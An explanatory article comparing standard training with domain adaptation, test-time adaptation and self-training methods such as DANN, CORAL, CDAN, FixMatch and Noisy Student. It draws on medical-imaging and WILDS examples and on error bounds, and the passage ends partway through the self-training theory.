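# Does unlabeled target data help? Domain adaptation and test-time adaptation compared with standard training

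## What is being compared, and what counts as a gain?

Domain adaptation is a branch of machine learning that deals with models trained on labeled examples in one setting and used in another, where examples are easy to get but labels are not. Tumor detection is a typical case. Pathologists at a few hospitals mark the cancer on their tissue slides, and engineers train a detector on those marks. Another hospital then wants to use the detector, but its laboratory stains tissue a little differently and its scanner has different color settings. The same kind of tumor looks different on the screen there, so the detector makes more mistakes. The new hospital has plenty of slides from its ordinary work, but nobody has marked them. Can engineers use those unmarked slides to improve the detector at the new hospital, and by how much?

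*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) turned this case into a public test. It uses small square patches cut from lymph-node slides of breast cancer patients at five hospitals, each labeled as tumor or normal tissue. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) added about three million unlabeled patches, about 600,000 of them from the hospital where the detector has to work. The problem persists in larger models. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten networks pretrained on big slide collections. According to the summary in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the internal features of all but one network could be used to predict a slide's medical center with 93 to 99 percent accuracy, and the networks' errors were traced to similarities between slides from the same center. *Contrastive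 fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) still treats stain and scanner sensitivity as a problem for the whole field.

The setting that supplies the labeled training data is the *source*, and the setting where the model will do its work is the *target*. *Standard training*, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), uses only the source. Given $n$ labeled examples $(x_i, y_i)$, it looks for the model $h$ with the smallest average error:

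$$L(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(h(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the penalty for one prediction. In classification it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class, so the penalty is about 0.1 if that probability was 90 percent and about 2.3 if it was 10 percent. The formula uses no target data. Papers on adaptation call a model trained this way the *source-only model*, and any method that uses unlabeled data has to beat it to be worth using.

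### Which data are available, and when

Sometimes no target data are available. A company that wants to sell one detector to every hospital can train it only on data from the hospitals it has access to, without knowing how well it will work at the others. Researchers call this problem domain generalization.

In *unsupervised domain adaptation*, developers have unlabeled target examples during training. They minimize the source loss plus a second term that involves the target data, $L_{\text{source}} + \lambda L_{\text{adapt}}$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term.

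In *test-time adaptation*, a trained model changes during use, based on the unlabeled inputs it receives. The source data is usually no longer available (hospitals, for example, often cannot share patient records along with a model). "Source-free" adaptation is a borderline case, in which a trained model adapts without source data but has a whole unlabeled target dataset to work with. Liang, He and Tan (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts*, count it as a kind of test-time adaptation, while Ericsson, Li and Hospedales (2023), in *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation*, treat the two as separate. The difference matters when interpreting results, because a method that can go over the target data many times has an easier task than one that sees each batch once.

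The methods fall into four families. The first trains a network to produce *domain-invariant features*, internal representations from which source and target examples cannot be told apart. The best known example is DANN, the domain-adversarial neural network, which trains against a classifier that separates the two domains. *Self-training* takes the model's own predictions on unlabeled examples, known as pseudo-labels, and trains on them as if they were true. Many versions use only the confident predictions, or train the model to give the same answer on altered copies of an example. *Self-supervised pretraining* learns features from unlabeled data through a made-up task, such as filling in hidden words or matching two altered versions of an image, before standard training on the source labels. *Test-time adaptation* makes small adjustments to a finished model, for example by changing some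 of its parameters so that its predictions on the latest batch become more confident. It needs little besides the incoming data, but leaves little chance to check the adjusted model before its predictions are used.

### How source and target can differ

Write $p(x)$ for how common each kind of input is, and $p(y \mid x)$ for the chance of each label given the input.

Under *covariate shift*, $p(x)$ changes but $p(y \mid x)$ does not. A new stain is roughly an example, because the slides look different but a pathologist would give any particular slide the same diagnosis in either hospital.

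Under *label shift*, the classes change in frequency while each class looks the same. Suppose a certain shadow appears on the chest X-rays of 80 percent of pneumonia patients and 10 percent of other patients. In a clinic where one patient in ten has pneumonia, 47 percent of patients with the shadow have the disease. In a ward where half the patients have pneumonia, the figure is 89 percent. A model that learned the clinic's odds will miss cases on the ward even though no image looks unusual.

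*Subpopulation shift* is a change in the mix of groups already present in training. Koh and colleagues give the example of a satellite dataset with far fewer images from Africa than from the Americas. A land-use classifier can do well on average over such data but badly in Africa.

A *spurious-correlation shift* occurs when a feature is correlated with the label in the source but not in the target. If training comments that mention a religion are abusive more often than the rest, a toxicity classifier can learn to treat the mention itself as a sign of abuse. It will then flag a harmless comment from someone who says they are a Christian.

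These distinctions matter because unlabeled target data provide information about $p(x)$ in the target but, by themselves, none about $p(y \mid x)$. Under covariate shift, only $p(x)$ changes, so unlabeled data provide the missing information. Under label shift, one can estimate the new class frequencies from unlabeled data, but only by assuming that each class still looks the same. If the relation between input and label has changed arbitrarily, no number of unlabeled examples will reveal the change. Real shifts seldom fit just one of these categories. For example, Koh and colleagues report that wildlife cameras in different places differ in lighting, color, camera angle, background and vegetation, as well as in how often each animal appears, so moving between them involves both covariate shift and label shift.

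Shifts also differ in their source. A *natural shift* arises from how people collected real data. An *image corruption* is noise, blur or similar damage that a program adds to clean pictures. Corruptions are convenient for experiments, but models that withstand them can still fail on natural shifts, so a gain on one is weak evidence of a gain on the other.

### Scores, ceilings and relative gain

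A model's *out-of-distribution* score is its score on the target. People usually compare it with an *in-distribution* score, measured on fresh examples from the source, and attribute the difference to the shift. Koh and colleagues point out that the target examples may also be harder for any model. For example, a model that finds wheat heads in photographs of fields might be trained in Europe and tested in North America. If wheat grows more densely in the North American fields, the heads there are harder to separate, even for a model trained on those fields. Koh and colleagues therefore keep the test images fixed and train a second model partly on target data. On wheat, the second model scored 63.3 percent and the ordinary one 49.6, so a fair estimate is that the shift lowered the score by about 14 points.

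Average accuracy can also hide poor performance on some groups. On a dataset of online comments, the standard model in the same study classified 92.2 percent of comments correctly overall, but only 56.0 percent in the worst combination of demographic group and label. The lower figure is the *worst-group accuracy*, which is normally the measure to look at for subpopulation shift.

To know whether a gain is large, one also needs to know how much there was to win. The *fully labeled ceiling* is the score of a model trained with true labels for the target, or for the data that the other methods get without labels. Sagawa and colleagues could measure it on four of their eight datasets because there they had created the "unlabeled" data by hiding labels. It is an informal limit, not a mathematical one. With it, *relative gain* is

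$$\text{relative gain} = \frac{\text{method} - \text{source-only}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{source-only}}$$

In the satellite land-use task, the score is accuracy in the worst region of the world. The source-only model got 34.8 percent, and a model trained with the true labels of the roughly 173,000 extra target images got 58.7, so the available improvement is 23.9 points. Noisy Student, a self-training method that trains each new network on labels from the previous one, reached 37.8. Its relative gain is 3.0 / 23.9, or +13 percent of the available improvement. FixMatch, a self-training method that renews its pseudo-labels at every training step, fell to 32.1, a relative gain of −2.7 / 23.9, or −11 percent. A relative gain below zero is called *negative transfer*, and it means the hospital or mapping agency would have done better to ignore its unlabeled data.

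Relative gain needs care when the ceiling is only slightly above the source-only score. On the comments data in the same study, the source-only model scored 66.6 percent in the worst group and the ceiling was 69.4. One extra point would count as a relative gain of 36 percent, yet the source-only model's score had a standard deviation of 1.6 points across repeated runs. Papers also define the ceiling differently. Ericsson and colleagues report a method that closes 70 percent of the gap between 63.5 and 72.4 percent, but their upper figure comes from the best *adapted* model, selected using target labels. No model in that comparison was trained on those labels, so the 70 percent is not comparable with the 13 percent above.

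### What a fair comparison holds equal

Both sides of the comparison should start from the same *backbone*, the pretrained network on which the task-specific model is built. Otherwise, a gain from a newer network can be mistaken for a gain from a better adaptation method.

They should also have the same *data augmentation*, which means training on randomly altered copies of each example (flipped, recolored or with a patch blanked out) that keep the original label. This is easy to overlook because many adaptation methods have augmentation built in, while plain standard training does not. On the hospital slides, augmentation alone raised standard training from 70.8 to 82.0 percent in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, without any unlabeled slides. Random recoloring happens to resemble a change of stain. A comparison that gave augmentation only to the adaptation method would have credited those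 11 points to the unlabeled data. Augmentation does not carry over to every kind of data. Cropping a photograph of a wheat field can cut off wheat heads that are still included in the label, and chemists have no well-developed equivalent for molecules.

Tuning effort is harder to equalize. Sagawa and colleagues tried ten random hyperparameter settings for nearly every method on each dataset, which is more even-handed than most comparisons. But ten tries explore a smaller share of the options for DANN, which has a penalty weight and separate learning rates, than for standard training, which has little to tune. This puts DANN at a disadvantage. However, they also gave the methods that use unlabeled data roughly twice the computation. It is hard to say which imbalance matters more.

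Chance also affects the results. Each training run starts from a *random seed*, which fixes the initial weights and the order of the data, so a different seed gives a different model. On the hospital slides, the standard deviation between runs of augmented standard training was 7.4 points. A comparison with one run per method could easily show a large gain or loss caused only by the seed. Sagawa and colleagues averaged three to ten runs, depending on the dataset, and scored every model on target examples they had not used for adaptation.

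Even when every method gets the same number of tuning attempts, choosing the best settings is difficult. Developers ordinarily hold back some labeled examples and keep the settings that do best on them, but in unsupervised adaptation only the source has labels. *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains that error on the source is a badly biased guide to error on the target when the two are far apart. Giving more weight to source examples that resemble the target corrects the bias under covariate shift, but the resulting estimates can be very unstable. Target labels would solve the problem, but anyone who has them could train on them instead. Researchers have often used them anyway. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2021) checked the official code of 35 papers and found that 30 repositories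 chose models using the full set of target labels. Choosing this way can raise accuracy considerably. *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging* (Xiong, Gallée and colleagues, 2026) tested a pool of adaptation methods on seven transfers between sets of brain scans or chest X-rays. Average accuracy was 90.8 percent when target labels guided the choice, 84.5 percent with the paper's own label-free rule, and 81.5 percent with the best earlier rule. Sagawa and colleagues tuned on labeled data kept apart from both the training and the test data, which for the slides came from another hospital. Others label a small number of target examples. *Selective Prediction Forgetting for Adaptation of Weakly Supervised Localization of Histology Images* (2026) mentions a team that labeled 300 target samples by hand just to choose its settings.

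## Why match source and target features, and how can it fail?

Methods that match source and target features rest on a theorem about how much a classifier's error can rise between one setting and another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that every classifier $h$ in a chosen family (all networks of one design, for example) satisfies

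$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + \varepsilon_{\text{joint}}$$

Here $\varepsilon_T(h)$ is the error on the target and $\varepsilon_S(h)$ the error on the source, which developers can estimate from labeled source examples.

Any two classifiers from the family disagree with each other on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs. The middle term, half of $d(S,T)$, is the largest difference between these two fractions over all pairs of classifiers. If some pair of tumor detectors disagrees on 5 percent of the old hospitals' slides and 30 percent of the new hospital's, this term is at least 0.25. Counting disagreements takes no labels, so unlabeled slides are enough to estimate the term. In practice, researchers usually estimate a simpler, related divergence by training a classifier to tell the domains apart. If that classifier's error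 rate is $e$, the estimate is $2(1-2e)$, which is 0 when the classifier does no better than chance and 2 when it is always right.

The *joint error* $\varepsilon_{\text{joint}}$ is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in the family can reach. (Papers usually write it as $\lambda$, but here $\lambda$ is the weight of an adaptation loss.) If pathologists at the new hospital used a different boundary between tumor and normal tissue, no single detector could match both the source and target labels, and the joint error would be large even though the slides would look the same as before. Nobody can compute the joint error without target labels, because one of its two terms is the error on the target.

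To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier with the smallest joint error. On the target, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}d(S,T)$ higher on the target than on the source, and on the source they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound. The full theorem adds a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the unlabeled samples grow.

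Standard training lowers only the source error. If a classifier works on raw inputs, the divergence is fixed by the data. A neural network, however, first turns each input into features, which training can change. If source and target features have the same distribution, any classifier that uses them will produce the same distribution of predictions in both domains, so the divergence is zero. This is the argument for learning domain-invariant features. It holds only if the joint error stays small as the features change, which the bound does not guarantee.

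### How DANN and CORAL match features

In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) made the classifier that distinguishes the domains part of the network. Their network, DANN, has three parts. An *encoder* turns an image into a list of numbers, its features. A *label head* predicts the class from the features, and a *domain head* uses the same features to predict whether the image came from the source or the target.

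In their image experiments, each training step used 128 images, half from each domain. The encoder computes features for all of them. The label head classifies the source half, and comparing its answers with the true labels gives the label loss. The domain head guesses the origin of all 128 images, which gives the domain loss. Training then adjusts the label head to lower the label loss and the domain head to lower the domain loss. It adjusts the encoder to lower the label loss and *raise* the domain loss, so that the features remain useful for classification while the domain head finds it harder to tell where they came from. In one formula:

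$$\min_{\text{encoder, label head}}\;\max_{\text{domain head}}\;\; L_{\text{label}} - \lambda\, L_{\text{domain}}$$

Ordinary training software works backward from a loss to calculate how each parameter affects it (the gradient), then changes every parameter to lower the loss. The encoder needs to raise the domain loss instead, so Ganin and colleagues inserted a *gradient reversal layer* between the encoder and the domain head. This layer passes features forward unchanged and flips the sign of the gradient on the way back, so the rest of the software can stay the same.

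The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly the encoder responds to the domain head. An untrained domain head gives mostly noise, so Ganin and colleagues started $\lambda$ at 0 and raised it toward 1 using $\lambda_p = 2/(1+e^{-10p}) - 1$, where $p$ is the fraction of training completed. $\lambda$ reaches 0.46 after 10% of training and 0.99 after 50%. After training, developers discard the domain head and use the encoder and label head as a normal classifier.

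A toy problem in the same paper shows the intended effect. The source is two interlocking crescents of points, one for each class, and the target is the same figure rotated by 35 degrees. A standard network separates the source crescents but misclassifies part of the rotated ones. DANN, with the same architecture, learns a boundary that classifies both sets perfectly.

CORAL, short for correlation alignment, does without a domain head. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, compare the covariances of the features, which describe how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together. With $d$ features and covariance matrices $C_S$ and $C_T$, the extra loss is

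$$L_{\text{CORAL}} = \frac{1}{4d^2}\,\lVert C_S - C_T\rVert_F^2$$

This loss is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries of the two matrices, scaled by the number of features. Training computes it on every batch and adds it to the label loss with a weight. Sun and Saenko chose the weight so that the two losses were about equal at the end of training. The original formula does not include the feature means, but widely used later versions, including the one in the WILDS code, also penalize differences in means.

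CORAL is simpler to train than DANN because no part of the network is trained against another, but it compares less of the two feature distributions. A feature that is always either −1 or +1, equally often, has the same mean and variance as a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, though the two distributions have very different shapes. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016), a chapter on the CORAL methods, acknowledges that they capture only second-order statistics. Both DANN and CORAL also depend on the label loss to keep the features informative. Sun and Saenko point out that an encoder that mapped every image to a single point would make the CORAL loss zero and the features useless.

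The section on WILDS covers how much either method gains on real-world shifts. Some of their failures follow from the objective itself, so more data or tuning cannot remove them.

### When class proportions differ

Suppose half the source slides show a tumor, while the target hospital takes mostly referred cancer patients and 90 percent of its slides do. If the features match perfectly, the label head receives the same mix of features from both hospitals, so it predicts "tumor" equally often in both. Call that share $r$. A classifier that predicts "tumor" for a share $r$ of slides when the true share is $\rho$ must be wrong on at least $|r-\rho|$ of them. Therefore

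$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \;\ge\; |r-0.5| + |0.9-r| \;\ge\; 0.4$$

Training on source labels pushes $r$ toward 0.5, so nearly all of this error falls on the target. A detector that makes no mistakes on the source will misread at least 40 percent of the target slides, because the encoder can match the two distributions only by placing 40 of every 90 target tumors among the source's normal tissue. Standard training imposes no such minimum error, so a detector that recognizes tumors equally well at both hospitals could have a low error at each. Wu, Winston and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, proved more generally that with two classes, exact matching and no source error, the target error is at least the difference between the source and target positive rates.

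Real encoders match features only approximately, which lowers the floor. If the detector can predict "tumor" 10 points more often on the target than on the source, the errors must sum to at least 0.3 instead of 0.4. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give a general bound of this kind:

$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(d_{JS}(Y_S, Y_T) - d_{JS}(Z_S, Z_T)\Big)^2$$

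The Jensen–Shannon distance $d_{JS}$ runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. The first $d_{JS}$ term here compares the class proportions $Y$ in the two domains, and the second compares the features $Z$. The bound applies whenever the class proportions differ at least as much as the features do. The reasoning is similar to that in the slide example. Predictions cannot differ more between domains than the features they are computed from, so if the true labels differ more than that, some predictions must be wrong.

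When one domain has 50 percent positives, the other has 90 percent, and the features match perfectly, the formula guarantees a total error of at least about 0.07, while direct counting gives 0.4. The formula therefore doesn't predict well how much damage matching will do in a given case, but it is useful for showing that when class proportions differ, better matching raises the minimum total error.

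Experiments on digits fit this account. Zhao and colleagues ran DANN between three collections of digit images whose class frequencies differ. Target accuracy rose during the first ten iterations and then slowly declined, while source accuracy kept improving. That alone could be ordinary overfitting. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, tested the cause more directly. They used handwritten digits as both source and target, but removed whole digit classes from the target. DANN's target error rose steadily as they removed more classes, although a model trained only on the source should cope easily because it has seen every remaining class. When they kept DANN's encoder but refitted the last part of the network with target labels, accuracy was almost as good as with full training on the target. The features still contained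 the information needed to tell the digits apart, but the label head trained on the source mapped them to the wrong classes.

### How matching can pair the wrong classes

Matching features can fail even when both domains have the same class proportions. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which each input is a single number. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0 and are labeled positive above −½. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2 and are labeled positive below 1½. Half the examples in each domain are positive, and the rule "positive between −½ and 1½" classifies all of them correctly.

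Now suppose the encoder adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both sets then fill the interval from 0 to 1 evenly, so their distributions match perfectly. But the source positives are now in the upper half and the target positives in the lower half. Any prediction at a given point is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so the two error rates always sum to 1. A classifier that is perfect on the source is wrong on every target example. The lower bound based on class proportions is 0 here, so it does not reveal the failure. In the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, the encoder reduces the divergence to 0 but raises the joint error from 0 to 1.

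The wrong mapping can look just as natural as the right one, as an example from Johansson and colleagues shows. To adapt their example to slides, suppose every source tumor has irregular cells and a pale background, while normal tissue has regular cells and a dark background. At the target hospital, the backgrounds are reversed. Half the slides at each hospital show tumors. An encoder that keeps only cell shape produces perfectly matched features and no source error, and so does one that keeps only background. Source labels and unlabeled target slides therefore give no basis for choosing between them, even though the detector based on cell shape is always right on the target and the one based on background is always wrong.

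They also prove that the joint error of classifiers built on a fixed encoder can never be smaller than that of the full family of networks, because fixing the encoder only removes options. Matching can therefore lower the part of the bound that developers can measure while raising the joint error, which they cannot measure. A flexible encoder makes this easier. Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018) note in *A DIRT-T Approach to Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* that if source and target inputs do not overlap, an encoder with unlimited capacity can rearrange the target arbitrarily to match the source features.

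Matching can still work, probably because training does not pick at random among the possible matches. If the encoder already places most target images near source images of the same class, small adjustments will tend to bring the right groups together. Results from Ganin and colleagues fit this explanation. DANN improved transfer from photographed house numbers to plain handwritten digits, where the features of the two domains already mixed fairly well before adaptation. In the opposite direction, the features started far apart, and DANN did not improve on the source-only accuracy of about 25 percent. In its digit experiments, *Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning* (2021) deliberately spoiled the starting arrangement by adding wrongly labeled target images to the source data, equal in number to 10 percent of the target set. The adaptation methods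 then aligned the wrong classes, and target accuracy fell sharply.

Good transfer also doesn't require matched features. An upper bound on error guarantees a small error when its terms are small, but a classifier can still do well when they are large. Ganin and colleagues found that, for product reviews, features from a network trained to reconstruct damaged text made the domains easier to tell apart than the raw data did, even though those features were known to help transfer. Contrastive pretraining can also help while leaving its features domain-specific (see the section on self-supervised pretraining).

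### Repairs and their assumptions

Defenders of feature matching accept most of these examples and change what they match. For example, *Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (2017) introduced CDAN, which takes account of class. It multiplies each feature by each predicted class probability and gives the results to DANN's domain head, so 256 features and 10 classes become 2,560 numbers. The domain head can then detect, for instance, that images classified as "3" look different in the two domains even if the overall distributions agree. A common version gives each image the weight $1+e^{-H}$, where $H$ measures how uncertain the prediction is. A certain prediction gets a weight of 2, and an even split over ten classes gets 1.1. CDAN is still in use. *Device Invariance using Domain Adaptation on Acoustic Scene Classification* (2026) applies it to sound recorded on different devices, and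 *Learning from imperfect quantum data via unsupervised domain adaptation with classical shadows* (2026) applies it to quantum data.

CDAN's weak point is that it has no target labels and must use the model's own predictions instead. These can steer each target group toward its proper class when they are mostly right, but wrong predictions reinforce the error. CDAN also cannot rule out a perfect swap. It computes its class predictions from the features, so if the features match exactly, the combination of features and predictions does too. In the one-number example above, CDAN's domain head, like DANN's, could not distinguish source from target. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020) proved in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* that the lower bound from class proportions also holds for CDAN, and for any number of classes.

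They propose reweighting the source before matching. In the hospital example, each source tumor slide would get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and each normal slide a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The weighted source then has 90 percent tumors, like the target, so matching no longer forces errors.

These weights can be estimated without target labels. Suppose the detector flags 90 percent of tumors and 20 percent of normal slides on the source, and flags 83 percent of all slides at the target hospital. If the first two rates also hold at the target hospital, the share of tumors $q$ there must satisfy $0.9q + 0.2(1-q) = 0.83$, so $q$ is 0.9. With many classes, this becomes a system of equations based on the classifier's confusion matrix, a table of how often it assigns each label to examples of each class. Tachet des Combes and colleagues solve the system approximately after every pass through the data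 and blend the answer with the previous weights, because exact solutions are unstable in small samples.

Their experiments show that reweighting helps when proportions differ. On Office-Home, a benchmark of everyday objects in several visual styles, they discarded 70 percent of the source images in half the classes. The source-only model scored 51.3 percent on the target, DANN 51.8, DANN with estimated weights 57.6, and DANN with the true weights 60.9. The mismatch had erased nearly all of DANN's benefit, and reweighting restored much of it. On similarly altered digits, plain DANN got worse after a few passes through the data while the reweighted version kept improving, which supports the view that unequal proportions, and not just overlong training, cause the decline. But the scores are the best target accuracy reached at any point in training, and identifying that point requires target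 labels.

Reweighting assumes *generalized label shift*: within each class, source and target features have the same distribution. The confusion matrix must also be invertible, which with two classes means only that the detector flags tumors and normal tissue at different rates. Matching can make the features agree within each class only if each class has its own region of feature space, and that region is the same in both domains. If the model swaps two classes, it violates this condition undetected. When all classes are equally common in both domains, the estimated weights are all 1 despite the swap, so reweighting changes nothing.

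Matching the overall features can also conflict with matching the features of each class. If tumors look the same in both hospitals and so does normal tissue, but tumors are more common in one, the overall mix of features must differ. *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* (2024) proves that the two goals are incompatible under label shift, provided that no class's feature distribution is a mixture of the others. Even perfect class-by-class matching leaves the class proportions different, so a classifier's predictions can still reflect the source's proportions, as in the pneumonia example earlier.

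Wu and colleagues relax the matching instead of reweighting it. They let feature frequencies differ, but cap how much more common any feature may be in the target than in the source. In the hospital example, a cap of 1.8 would allow a perfect detector. A tight cap forces errors again, while a loose one weakens the guarantee if the detector makes mistakes on the source. The guarantee also requires a smooth encoder and classes that form connected, well-separated groups, so that correct labels can carry over from regions the source covers to nearby regions it does not.

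Shu and colleagues explicitly make a similar assumption, that inputs form clusters and each cluster belongs to a single class. They then train the model to be confident on target examples and to give stable predictions under small changes to the input. This pushes the boundary between classes out of crowded regions and rules out matches that cut through the middle of a cluster. But if an entire cluster of target tumor slides ends up among the source's normal slides, the model can be confident and stable on all of them and still be wrong.

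## How does a model learn from its own guesses?

In self-training, the model learns from pseudo-labels, which are its own predictions on the target data, instead of matching source and target features. These labels contain nothing the model had not already predicted, so whether self-training helps depends on how the model's errors are spread over the target data and on whether training does more than repeat the predictions.

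### Pseudo-labeling and FixMatch

The simplest version, pseudo-labeling, works one batch at a time. The model computes class probabilities $p(y \mid u_j)$ for each unlabeled image $u_j$. If the highest probability reaches a threshold $\tau$, the most likely class becomes the pseudo-label $\hat y_j$. Otherwise the image has no effect on this step. For a batch of $m$ unlabeled images, the extra loss is

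$$L_{\text{pseudo}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[\max_y p(y \mid u_j) \ge \tau\big]\;\ell\big(h(u_j),\, \hat y_j\big)$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.95, and the model gives one slide a 97 percent chance of showing a tumor and another slide 80 percent. Training treats the first slide as a certain tumor, which pushes the 97 toward 100, and ignores the second. The total loss is $L_{\text{source}} + \lambda L_{\text{pseudo}}$. Early predictions are poor, so in the version that Sagawa and colleagues tested, $\lambda$ starts at 0 and rises steadily until 40 percent of the way through training. Every new batch gets its labels from the latest version of the model.

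On its own, this mostly makes the model more confident in what it already predicts. Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, made the task harder by altering each unlabeled image in two ways. The light alteration, $w$, is a random flip and a small shift. The heavy one, $s$, randomly distorts the image's colors or geometry and blanks out a patch. The model predicts a class for the light copy, and a confident prediction becomes the label for the heavy copy:

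$$L_{\text{FixMatch}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[\max_y p(y \mid w(u_j)) \ge \tau\big]\;\ell\big(h(s(u_j)),\, \hat y_j\big)$$

If the model recognizes a tumor in a slide's normal colors, it has to recognize the tumor in strange colors too. Sohn and colleagues set the threshold $\tau$ to 0.95 and kept $\lambda$ at 1 throughout training. They saw no need to raise $\lambda$ gradually, because few predictions pass the threshold early in training and more pass later.

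The method depends on the difference between the two copies. When both were lightly altered, accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, peaked at 45 percent and then collapsed to 12 percent, barely better than chance. Heavily altering both made training diverge early. A low threshold let in more images but lowered accuracy by more than 1.5 points, so Sohn and colleagues concluded that the quality of pseudo-labels matters more than their number. But Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, point out that a high threshold can discard a large part of the data, which also lowers accuracy.

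### Noisy Student

FixMatch uses one network both to produce labels and to learn from them. Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, split the work between two:

1. Train a *teacher* on the labeled images until it stops improving.
2. Use the finished teacher to label the unlabeled images, without altering them.
3. Train a *student*, at least as large as the teacher, on the true labels and the pseudo-labels together, with noise.
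4. Make the student the new teacher and return to step 2.

With $n$ labeled and $m$ unlabeled images, the student's loss is

$$L_{\text{student}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(h_{\text{noisy}}(x_i),\, y_i\big) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ell\big(h_{\text{noisy}}(u_j),\, \tilde y_j\big)$$

The labels $\tilde y_j$ stay fixed until the student finishes training. The noise consists of heavy image alterations, dropout (switching off random units of the network) and stochastic depth (skipping random layers).

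In the original experiments, the labels were usually *soft*, meaning the teacher's full list of probabilities instead of a single class. Without noise, a student that copied the teacher exactly would already have the lowest possible loss on the unlabeled images, so it would have nothing to learn from them. Most of the measured gain did come from noise. With 1.3 million unlabeled images, a network that scored 83.3 percent under standard training reached 83.9 with noise and 83.2 without it. With 130 million, the scores were 84.0 for standard training, 85.1 with noise and 84.3 without. Xie and colleagues suspect that the remaining gain comes from the randomness of training itself.

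### Refreshing the labels often or rarely

When a model updates its labels with every batch, it can use each improvement immediately, but its errors become training labels just as quickly, and the first labels come from a half-trained model. With Noisy Student, a finished model produces all the labels, but getting better labels requires another full training run.

Xie and colleagues found in preliminary tests that methods with constantly changing labels worked less well on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that this may also explain why Noisy Student did better than FixMatch on hospital slides and satellite images. However, their version of FixMatch also differed from their Noisy Student in using a confidence threshold and no dropout.

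*Real-Time Source-Free Object Detection* (VCR, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) varied how often the teacher is updated within one method. The teacher is a running average of past students, with parameters updated by $\theta_T \leftarrow \mu\theta_T + (1-\mu)\theta_S$. Updating it once per pass through the target data worked better than after every training step. Some other methods have no separate teacher and instead make the current model more confident. This is entropy minimization, which the section on corrupted images explains.

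### The original successes

FixMatch and Noisy Student became well known for results on benchmarks with no deliberate shift between training and test data. With only 250 labeled images from CIFAR-10, FixMatch reached 94.9 percent accuracy, compared with about 50 percent for plain pseudo-labeling. The labeled and unlabeled images came from the same dataset, so the difficulty was a shortage of labels rather than a shift in the data. STL-10 includes images from outside its ten classes in the unlabeled data, and FixMatch still reached about 95 percent with 1,000 labels.

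Xie and colleagues used 300 million unlabeled photographs from the JFT collection. Three rounds of Noisy Student raised a network's ImageNet accuracy from 85.5 percent with standard training to 87.6, 88.1 and then 88.4 percent. On a set of especially difficult photographs, accuracy rose from 49.6 to 83.7 percent. Many JFT images belonged to none of the ImageNet classes, but Xie and colleagues brought the two sources closer together by keeping only images that a first model classified with more than 30 percent confidence and balancing the number per class. A hospital that filtered its slides this way might discard those that its new stain has made hard to recognize.

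Methods that learn from unlabeled data still commonly assume that labeled and unlabeled examples come from the same distribution. *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning* (2025) lists this assumption as a limitation of its own method and of many others.

### How correct labels can spread

A model can improve on its own labels if its errors sit among correctly labeled examples of the same class. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, turned this idea into a theorem. They call two images *neighbors* if small alterations can turn both into the same picture, and they make three assumptions:

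- *A mostly correct start.* The teacher mislabels less than a third of every class.
- *Expansion.* Any small group of images from one class has a neighborhood within that class at least $c$ times as large as the group, with $c$ greater than 3. No pocket of tumor slides is cut off from the other tumors.
- *Separation.* Alterations almost never turn an image of one class into an image of another.

Suppose training fits the pseudo-labels as well as it can while giving neighbors the same prediction. Where a mislabeled group touches correctly labeled neighbors, it has to override one side or the other. Expansion means that the correctly labeled neighbors outnumber the mislabeled group, so overriding the wrong labels costs less. The result is

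$$\text{student error} \;\le\; \frac{2}{c-1}\,\text{teacher error} + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu$$

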